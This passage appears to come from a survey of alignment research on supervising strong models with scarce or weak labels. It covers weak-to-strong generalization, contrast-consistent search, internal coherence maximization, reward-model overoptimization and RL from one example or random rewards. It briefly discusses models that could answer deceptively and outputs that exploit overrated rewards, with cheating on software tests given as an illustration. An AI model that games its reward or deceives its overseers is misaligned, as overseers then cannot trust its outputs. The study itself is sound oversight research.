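The student must already know what its supervisor is trying to teach. In the original experiments it very often did, since the pretraining data contained human discussions of similar questions. On many language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning. Knowledge that a future model works out for itself and no person has written down might be much harder to elicit. The AlexNet test is some evidence against this worry, because the student's vision network was pretrained without labels. But the task was to name objects that people recognize easily.

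The student must also find the truth easier to learn than its supervisor's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of those mistakes, which is encouraging, but their pretraining had taught them little about how small language models go wrong. Pretraining teaches models a great deal about human errors, so a future model might find those much easier to imitate. In the test that included the supervisor's answer in the question, easy imitation eliminated nearly all of the gain. Burns and colleagues say their results may be too optimistic because of both this difference in errors and the ease of elicitation.

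The small supervisors had also learned their tasks from trusted labels, so their judgements were useful on average. People may have had no such training in judging a research plan or a safety argument. If they are wrong more often than right about some class of cases, the theory of Lang and colleagues doesn't apply to that class. Researchers could check this by having people with limited knowledge supervise a strong model on questions that experts can answer. Burns and colleagues suggested using children of about eight or nine as the supervisors.

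Burns and colleagues also assumed that a pretrained model has no long-term goals and so doesn't answer deceptively. They measured how accurately reward models predicted preferences, but didn't use them to train another model. A reward model that is right on 80% of ordinary pairs could fail badly when used this way, because the training would favor outputs that the reward model overrates.

Measuring PGR also takes many trusted labels. Researchers need them to train the supervisor and the ceiling model, and to test both models and the student. Burns and colleagues checked students against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, though they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks aside. If the supervisor, student and ceiling have accuracies of 60%, 65% and 70%, PGR is 0.5. With 1,000 trusted test labels and unrelated errors, the standard error of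 that estimate is about 0.18. Reducing it to 0.05 takes nearly 14,000 labels, though testing all three models on the same questions may reduce this number somewhat. On a task that nobody can judge, there is no ceiling to measure, so PGR is undefined.

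## Getting correct answers on hard tasks without labels for them

When nobody can judge answers to a hard task, a developer may still be able to label easier versions of it and hope the model applies the same rule to the hard ones. Checking the model's answers for contradictions gives further evidence, because correct answers never contradict one another, however hard the questions are.

### Labels on easier questions

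Easy-to-hard generalization means doing well on hard questions after training only on easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured it with the supervision gap recovered (SGR), a close relative of PGR:

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. They come from a model trained on easy questions, one trained on hard questions, and one with no training examples. If those models score 58%, 60% and 50%, SGR is 80%.

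The tests covered school science, college-level science and maths, trivia, and maths word problems. Hase and colleagues rated difficulty in several ways, such as by school grade or number of reasoning steps. SGR was between 70% and 100% for Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, with at most ten examples in the prompt. Ten easy questions can't teach a model college physics, so they presumably elicited knowledge it already had.

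Easy labels can also be a better buy than hard ones. When Hase and colleagues assumed a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, spending the money on easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. On the college questions, easy labels were also better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. These error rates are realistic, since even people with physics doctorates can get up to 40% of some specialized problems wrong.

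The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, SGR was 74% after training on eighth-grade questions and 57% after training on third-grade ones. The models may have seen some test questions during pretraining. Every hard question in the study also had a known answer, so the results may not carry over to questions that no one can answer.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained a reward model on easy problems and used it to judge solutions to harder ones. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, so they expected skill at judging to carry over to harder problems better than skill at solving. They took competition maths problems with five levels of difficulty and used solutions only from levels 1 to 3 to train the reward model to score both the steps and the final answer of a solution. It then scored attempts at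 harder problems.

On a test covering all five levels, a 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem. Using the reward model's scores to choose between them gave the right answer on 52.5% of problems. Taking the most common of 256 answers, without the reward model, gave 46.0%. Sun and colleagues also used the reward model for reinforcement learning. A smaller model trained this way outperformed versions trained on solutions or correct final answers for problems at every level.

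Later results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had done on them, rather than by human judgments of difficulty. Neither training on easy questions nor training on hard ones consistently improved results across the full range of difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small planning problems improved results on larger ones with every method except plain fine-tuning, but accuracy still fell as the problems grew.

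How difficulty is measured may explain part of the disagreement. The human measures that Hase and colleagues used correlated only weakly with one another, so a question that people find hard may not be hard for a model. The human measures are the relevant ones for alignment because they determine which questions a developer can label.

### Searching for truth inside a model

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to get correct answers without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in a model's internal representations that is logically consistent in the way truth is, for example by giving a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Anthropic's automated researchers later combined CCS with weak labels.

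The method turns each question into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes", *x*⁺, and another that ends in "No", *x*⁻. The model reads both, and the method records its internal activations, which are long lists of numbers. The most obvious difference between the two lists is the last word, so the method subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No". It then trains a probe, a simple function that turns activations into a probability *p* that the text is true. The probe minimizes the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions:

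consistency = [ *p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻)) ]²

confidence = [ min( *p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻) ) ]²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the confidence term is zero when at least one of them is 0. A probe that always answers 0.5 has a consistency term of zero, but its confidence term is 0.25. A probe that calls everything false has a confidence term of zero, but its consistency term is 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a lower total than either probe, 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

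These terms don't determine which end of the direction means "true". Suppose a probe gives every true text a probability of 1 and every false text a probability of 0. Swapping all the ones and zeros leaves both terms at zero, so a probe that is always wrong fits as well as one that is always right. One trusted label is enough to choose between them.

With a less accurate probe that is right 71% of the time, a single random label gives the wrong sign 29% of the time. A majority vote of nine labels gives the right sign about 91% of the time, and a majority vote of 27 about 99%. Burns and colleagues avoided the issue by reporting whichever sign was more accurate on the test questions, which uses a little information from the test labels. They also suggested a way to find the sign without labels. If two statements fall at opposite ends, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" gives a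 false statement. The end where the joint statement falls should then be the false end, provided the model understands "and".

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. One of the models, UnifiedQA, became 9.5 points less accurate when absurd answers preceded the question, while CCS's accuracy on the same model barely changed. Correct answers before the question had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar prompt rather than from a difference between the model's internal knowledge and its answers.

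### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no property of a question satisfies these conditions. Burns and colleagues had hoped that few features of a model other than truth would. Let *p*(*x*⁺) be 1 if the question has any given property, such as an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p*(*x*⁻) be the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms are zero.

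The theorem doesn't imply that a simple probe can represent every such property or that training will find it. The property the probe learns depends on inductive bias, and in experiments it tended to be the one most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of its runs identified the added word perfectly.

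In a more realistic test, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. The probes may only have been detecting whether the last word matched the word Alice used. In a third test, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies and right answers about everything else. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies.

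CCS also made much the same predictions as a method that just finds the direction along which the contrast pairs differ most. That method uses no logic, so CCS's performance probably comes mostly from the pairs themselves.

### Internal coherence maximization

Negation is a weak constraint because it applies to one question at a time. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a requirement that connects different questions. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. They call this mutual predictability. The score of a labelled set *D* is

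*U*(*D*) = α · Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Here *P* is the probability the pretrained model assigns to label *y*ᵢ for example *x*ᵢ when its prompt contains the other examples and their labels. The constant α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing statements. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Exactly one statement in each pair must be true, which reduces the 16 possible labellings to four. One of these favours honesty and cheating, and another favours lying and correct code. The labels within each of these two predict one another poorly. The remaining two labellings are exact opposites, and CCS has no way to choose between them.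 Here, the one that favours honesty and correct code scores higher because the model learned in pretraining how people use the word "harmless".

Trying every labelling of a real dataset would take far too long, so the method searches step by step.

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, favouring unlabelled ones that have a logical connection to those already labelled. It can also return to an example that already has a label.
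3. It puts the other labelled examples in the model's prompt and takes the label that the model finds most probable.
4. If the new label contradicts another, it compares all the consistent ways to label that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. It accepts the result if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by an amount *d*, it still accepts with probability *e*^(−*d*/*T*), where *T* starts at 10 and gradually falls.
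6. It repeats steps 2 to 5, then fine-tunes the model on the finished labels.

Accepting some worse results lets the search escape early mistakes. With the published settings, a score drop of 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Repairing contradictions before comparing scores also helps, because a correct label can overturn wrong ones that conflict with it. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one dataset fell only moderately.

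The table shows test accuracy after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models on labels from different sources. The last column is for a CCS probe, which involves no fine-tuning.

| Task | Trusted labels | Ordinary human labels | ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | not reported | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | not reported | 90.9% | 63.0% |
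| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | not reported | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | not reported | 79.7% | not reported |

These results were so strong for a method that uses no labels that Wen and colleagues became suspicious, deleted the correct labels from their files and ran everything again. On the last task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so human labels could hardly have taught the ability that the method elicited.

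ICM also compared well with small sets of human labels in a more practical test. Wen and colleagues trained reward models from Claude Sonnet 4, using either 5,000 comparisons labelled by ICM or human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. On a standard test of reward models, the ICM version did 6% better than one trained on 512 human labels, but worse on average than one trained on 5,000. They then used reinforcement learning to train one assistant with each kind of reward model. The two assistants scored about the same overall, though the ICM one was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models did the scoring, so any errors it shares with either assistant wouldn't show up in the scores.

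Mutual predictability seems to matter more than logic. Without the logical checks, accuracy on misconceptions fell only slightly. On the comparisons of replies, however, the search nearly always gave every example the same label, which made the labels easy to predict from one another but useless.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) uses an argument similar to the Occam bound to explain why such methods work. The pretrained model serves as the prior, and a set of answers is coherent if this prior can describe it briefly. That leaves fewer plausible rules to choose from using a few trusted labels. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists other methods without labels, which reward a model for confidence or for agreeing with its own most common answer.

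A prior helps only if the intended rule is simple under it. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in pretraining connects the sun with good poetry. A few labelled pairs might have revealed the rule, which coherence alone could not do.

### Three kinds of realistic data

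Most of these successes came from convenient datasets, in which truth was a prominent feature, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these conveniences one at a time and found that no method they tested did well reliably. They tested prompting methods, CCS and other probes on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They also tested an easy-to-hard probe, which learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. In place of ICM, they used a similar method that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels examples with its own earlier labels in the prompt.

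#### Prominent features other than truth

One dataset paired a right and a wrong solution to each maths problem. When the prompt included a claim that a professor agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

Another dataset contained political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy, as they should. But nearly every method's answers still matched leaning better when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. Similarly, in a dataset of online comments, when the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, nearly every method's answers matched toxicity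 about as well as explicitness, or better.

#### Imbalanced training data

Developers often have many safe examples and few or no dangerous ones. Canavan and colleagues tested this situation with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which didn't use those sequences, scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

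Imbalance can hurt CCS because of the step that removes the effect of the last word. If every claim in the training set is correct, each text ending in "True" is true and each text ending in "False" is false, so removing the difference between the endings should also remove the difference in truth. The same argument applies if every claim is wrong. CCS did get much worse on maths when all the training solutions were correct, but it did as well as usual, or better, when they were all wrong. Canavan and colleagues had no explanation for this.

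#### Questions without a right answer

The third test mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths. The share would be near 100% for an ideal method and 50% for one that scored both kinds of claim alike. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but none reached a share of 60%, which means they were about as confident about the political claims as about the maths.

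#### What combining methods repaired

Canavan and colleagues had hoped that easy labels could steer a probe away from irrelevant features while consistency adapted it to the hard task, so they trained one probe on both at once. They also built ensembles that combined the scores of 128 or 256 different probes, in case at least one of them tracked the truth. Some ensembles weighted each probe by its agreement with the others, and some by its accuracy on the easy labels.

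Ensembling made the methods more robust to some of the irrelevant features. Only ensembles built from the main directions of variation followed accuracy rather than political leaning when the prompt asked for accuracy. But neither idea worked on all three challenges. On the malware task with few or no malicious examples, the mixed methods did worse than the large model's easy-to-hard probe alone, and none of them fixed the overconfidence about politics.

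The study didn't test ICM itself or methods that fine-tune the whole model, which might do better. But some of its choices favoured the methods it did test. For example, Canavan and colleagues chose whichever sign gave the better score for the probes trained without labels. Developers using such a method to catch lawbreaking that people can't notice would have no correct labels to test it against, so it could fail without anyone knowing.

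### Choosing among consistent features with a few labels

Trusted labels remain important because of these failures. Suppose a search without labels finds *k* equally consistent and confident features, and exactly one of them represents truth. Each label rules out the features that give the wrong answer on the labeled example.

If a model has four features, for what is true, what most people believe, what the user believes, and what would appear in a biology textbook from 1950, and each feature also has a reverse, then *k* is 8 and three labels can be enough.

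- Everyone agrees that cats are mammals. Labelling this "true" rules out all four reversed features.
- The user repeats the popular belief that lightning never strikes the same place twice. Labelling this "false" rules out popular belief and the user's belief.
- The textbook gives the number of chromosomes in a human cell as 48, which biologists corrected to 46 a few years later. Labelling 48 "false" rules out the textbook, and only truth remains.

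In the ideal case, each label rules out half of the remaining features, so choosing one of *k* features takes log₂ *k* labels, rounded up. That is 10 labels for 1,024 features and 20 for a million. No strategy that relies on yes-or-no labels can guarantee success with fewer.

Choosing the right cases to label greatly reduces the number of labels needed. If each wrong feature differs from truth on only 1% of cases, the developer needs labels on about 990 randomly chosen cases to rule out all 1,023 wrong features with 95% confidence. The developer therefore has to find cases where the features disagree, which can be done without labels by comparing the features' answers.

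Real features are noisier than this. If the best one is right on 90% of cases, a single label might rule it out. The developer could instead label nine cases that split the features in the same way and keep the group that is right on most of them. Ten such rounds would use 90 labels and, if the errors are independent, would wrongly eliminate the best feature less than 1% of the time.

Burns (2022), in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, guessed that a very capable model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features. Choosing among them would take one to three bits, and even ten would be manageable. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed about the number of features, since predicting internet text could require features for the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. But the number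 of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so even a very long list would require few labels. The harder problems are finding every feature, including the true one, and having correct labels for the cases that distinguish them.

### When no label separates truth from belief

If we replace the 1950 textbook with what today's best experts believe, the first two labels work as before, but the third has to come from a case where the experts are wrong. A developer who relies on those experts for labels can't get one. Both features fit every label the developer can trust, so at least two candidates always remain. This is the diamond example again, with the experts' beliefs in the role of the human simulator. Here too, a mistaken label would favour the wrong candidate.

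Easy questions don't help here, because the experts are right about them. More consistency may not help either. A thorough search might expose some contradictions in people's beliefs, but a model could also represent what a careful person would believe after resolving all of them. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* lists a more basic problem, which is that nobody knows whether making a model consistent on a fixed number of related questions is enough to make it consistent overall.

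To tell a feature for the model's own belief from one for human belief without labels, Burns suggested looking at questions that are too hard for people. The feature for human belief should give a probability near 50% on these questions, while the feature for the model's belief should give one near 0% or 100%. This works only on questions that people know they can't answer, so it fails where they are confidently wrong. The results on political values also show that a probability near 0% or 100% doesn't always reflect a fact.

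Some trusted labels separate what is true from what people believe, because they come from how events turned out. A developer can record a model's forecasts and the experts' forecasts before an experiment, then wait for the result. Each result that surprises the experts is a case where they were wrong and the correct answer is known. A few of these cases could be more useful than thousands of labels on questions that experts find easy. They are slow to collect, though. Using them to choose a feature also assumes that the same feature tracks truth on questions that no experiment will settle.

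## What more labels buy in reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, a model keeps producing new outputs, and each one needs a reward. There are too many to label individually, so the rewards come from a reward model or, when answers can be checked automatically, from a program. When answers can be checked this way, training on a handful of problems can sometimes change a model's behaviour a great deal.

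### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model gives each output a number, *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a prediction:

*P*(person prefers A to B) = *e*^*r*(A) / ( *e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B) )

Suppose two summaries score 1.2 and 0.2. The formula gives 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or a 73% probability that a person prefers the first summary. If the person does, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the person prefers the second, the loss is 1.31 and training moves the scores closer together, with a gradient about 2.7 times as large. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference between them matters. A comparison therefore shows which output is better, but not whether either is acceptable.

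With a trained reward model, an agent can learn a task from few human comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues needed 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot the backflip mentioned earlier. Each comparison was between two clips, each one to two seconds long, so the person saw at most an hour of footage. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. On eight standard control tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward.

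Those true rewards were simple functions of positions, distances and speeds, which helps explain why so few labels were enough. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, agents did as well as ordinarily trained agents on some games and much worse on others.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all of them at the start of training, when the agents still played badly. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, causing very long rallies. The reward model had been trained on the agents' early play but was then used to evaluate quite different play.

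### Where true reward peaks

Training too hard against an imperfect reward model eventually makes the outputs worse, which researchers call overoptimization. Measuring it with people would take an enormous number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They could then optimize against a proxy and check the gold score, the true reward in this setting, as often as they liked.

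Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the original model writes *n* answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model's parameters, with the proxy's score as the reward. Both methods shift the outputs away from the original model's. Gao and colleagues measured this shift by the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the new system's outputs. For best-of-*n*, it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The laws use its square root, *d*.

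| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| True reward at distance *d* | *d*(α − β*d*) | *d*(α − β ln *d*) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | *e*^(α/β − 1) |
| True reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β*e*^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | *e*^(α/β) |

The true reward starts at zero, which is the original model's average. The constant α sets how quickly it rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains erode. Both constants depend on the proxy's size and its training data. The last three rows follow from the first by calculus. The reinforcement learning law fails very close to *d* = 0, where it would make the curve infinitely steep.

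Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The true reward from best-of-*n* then peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, which means picking the best of about 147 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 lowers the true reward to 0.66, even though the proxy's score is higher. In reinforcement learning, small changes in β matter even more. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the maximum true reward from 1.8 to 3.1 and moves the peak from *d* = 4.5 to *d* = 10.3.

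Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* law using data up to *n* = 1,000, then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning law also fits well for methods that adjust a model directly on human comparisons, without training a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length, a suspected cause of the decline, did not remove it.

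### How the number of comparisons changes the curve

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher true reward and less overoptimization, and large proxies generally improved faster than small ones. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for how α and β depend on the proxy's size, but not for how they depend on the number of comparisons.

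To explain the shape of the curves, they suggested that random error in the proxy wastes some of the optimization, because the search partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score. With well-behaved noise, this makes the gain smaller but never reverses it. The decline probably comes from outputs unlike any in the training comparisons. If longer answers were always better in those comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

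This suggests that the timing of labels can matter as much as their number. Suppose a developer splits a run into *k* equal stretches and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the true reward at the end rises by β*d* ln *k*. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and *d* = 4.5, four stretches instead of one would raise it from 1.8 to about 4.3. The formula must fail when *k* is large, and each reward model needs enough new labels to be as good as the last. Still, the formula agrees with what happened in Pong.

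As a safeguard, developers often penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked like stopping training early and gave no higher true reward at any given distance from the starting point. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

### Better reward models from the same labels

The figure of 2,000 comparisons applies to reward models built on GPT-3 and may differ for other models. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model to write pairs of answers to prompts, which needs no preference labels, and then trained it to pick the better answer in a pair. The table shows how accurately it judged summaries after learning from 5,000 labelled comparisons.

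| Unlabelled training beforehand | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 general pairs, none of them summaries | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs, including some summaries | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

The same labels therefore helped a model much more if it had already seen what the alternatives look like. In another test, GRAM reached 75.6% with 3,000 labelled summaries, against 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000. This comparison somewhat overstates what 3,000 labels can do, because GRAM had already learned from a large set of general preference labels.

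The form of the reward model also matters. Wang, Gan and colleagues used the same comparisons to train an ordinary scoring network and a model that names the better answer in words. The scoring network was more accurate on test pairs similar to the training data (69.3% against 66.8%) but less accurate on a benchmark of unfamiliar pairs (74.1% against 80.0%). A developer relying on accuracy on held-out labels from the same source would have chosen the wrong model. In best-of-*n* sampling, the true quality of answers chosen by the baseline reward models began to fall at a KL divergence of about 3, which corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 54 answers. GRAM largely avoided this decline up to 244 answers, the most tested.

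### Pseudo-labels for preferences

Most collections of model answers contain only one answer per prompt, so there is no second answer to compare it with. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSPO, a method for using these collections.

1. The model trains on a small set of labelled pairs. Its score for an answer is the average log-probability it gives the answer's tokens, times a constant, and training raises the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones.
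2. The method estimates how the scores of preferred and rejected answers are distributed, and finds the threshold that would misclassify the fewest. If preferred answers scored around −1.0 and rejected ones around −1.6, with equal spread, the threshold would be −1.3.
3. Each unpaired answer above the threshold gets the pseudo-label "preferred", and each one below it "rejected". Training treats the answer as if a person had compared it with an imaginary answer exactly at the threshold.
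4. The weight gradually moves from the labelled pairs to the pseudo-labelled answers, and the method keeps updating the threshold as the scores change.

The experiments used 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback, a standard set of comparisons, with 20,786 unpaired answers. The table gives length-adjusted win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Method | 611 labelled pairs (1%) | 6,113 labelled pairs (10%) |
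|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Mistral 7B | best alternative | 18.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | SSPO | 14.8% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | best alternative | 14.9% | 16.7% |

On Mistral, 611 pairs with pseudo-labels beat every alternative that had ten times as many pairs, but on Llama 3 the method had no advantage until it had the larger set. UltraFeedback's comparisons also come from an AI judge, so these results show how well a model can learn an AI's preferences from few examples, and human preferences may be harder to learn.

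A toy experiment in the same paper suggests where some of the benefit comes from. The task was to prefer the shortest word in a list to the longest. With half the labels deliberately reversed, SSPO was right 75.7% of the time when given ten labelled pairs and 56.3% when given 100. Labels that are reversed half the time contain no information about which way the preference runs, so the accuracy with ten pairs presumably came from the model's existing tendencies. When those tendencies happen to match the intended rule, the model can appear to have learned it from a few labels. SSPO also uses the same threshold for every prompt, although a correct answer to an obscure question may well score lower than a fluent wrong answer to an easy one.

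### Confident weak judges

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) used the Bradley–Terry formula to train a very small model, with 125 million or 500 million parameters, on a portion of the human comparisons, then had it label the rest. A larger model learned from those labels, each weighted by the small model's confidence. The weight is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability the small model gives to its own choice. A score difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, and a difference of 3 gives 0.9, so near-ties have little effect on training.

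With 20% of the human labels, about 34,000 comparisons, the larger model scored 70.3%, while one trained on all the labels scored 69.7%. With 30%, the method scored higher in seven of eight settings and two points lower in the other. This is surprising because the small models agreed with people on only 63% to 69% of comparisons. People often disagree about near-ties, so giving little weight to near-ties may remove more noise than the small models add.

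The measure leaves room for doubt. The score is how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer above its starting point's. The starting points differed between methods, since each had first learned from the answers that its own labels favoured, and a weaker starting point is easier to beat. The pairs on which a small model is confident are probably also the ones where the separate reward model scores one answer much higher, so both models may be responding to the same obvious differences. Each result comes from a single run, and with 1,000 test prompts, sampling error alone would be about 1.5 points. The results seem fairly solid evidence that confident weak labels can replace most human ones, but not yet that they are better.

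Weighting by confidence also shares the weakness of confidence thresholds in self-training, since it gives the most weight to labels that are confidently wrong.

### One maths problem

Where a program can check the final answer, there is no reward model to exploit. The most common method has the model write several solutions to a problem, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the solution's weight in the training update. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

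Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same result as training on 1,209 problems. Before step 100, the model was already solving the training problem almost every time, but its test scores kept improving for well over a thousand steps. By the end, its solutions to the training problem were multilingual gibberish with the correct working mixed in, while its solutions to the test problems were still readable.

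Wang, Yang and colleagues chose the problem by first training on all 1,209 and ranking them by how much the success rate varied, so the selection used far more than one label. The choice didn't matter much, since nearly every problem they tried individually gave a gain of about 30 points, including the one ranked last.

One of the best problems is to find a wind speed. The answer recorded as its label, 12.8, is slightly wrong, because the true value rounds to 12.7. Before training, the model gave 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts. The researchers varied the label to see what it contributed.

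| Answer rewarded | Best accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| 12.8 (recorded answer) | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (correct) | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes produces it) | 57.0% |
| 929725 (wrong, and the model never produces it) | 64.4% |
| none, only a term that makes outputs more varied | 63.4% |

Nearly three quarters of the gain came without using any labels. Much of it came from fixing the format of the answers, and Wang, Yang and colleagues found that this was also true of the gain from training on the full set.

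### Random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues went further and rewarded answers by coin toss. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the same benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. The Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the model.

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can raise Qwen models' maths scores. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a step that limits how far each update can go. Under random rewards, clipping can amplify whatever the model already tends to do, and the Qwen models tend to reason by writing code, which works well on maths. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead describes clipping under random rewards as mainly changing how varied the outputs are. It also warns that Qwen's maths models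 are very sensitive to prompt wording, so a badly chosen prompt can make the starting score look too low.

Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training on meaningless rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, since *Checking the Checkers* also cites gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

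*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. In one experiment, the prompts were strings of random tokens, with or without an instruction to solve a maths problem. The rewards were random in both cases, but the results differed sharply. The instruction can prompt useful behaviour, and some of the random updates then happen to reinforce it.

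### Letting the model vote

A developer with no answer labels can have the model attempt each problem many times and reward the attempts that reach the most common answer. This helps if the most common answer is usually right. If a model's individual attempts are right 45% of the time but its most common answer is right on 60% of problems, training could raise its accuracy to 60%. On the other 40% of problems, training would make the model more confident in a wrong answer.

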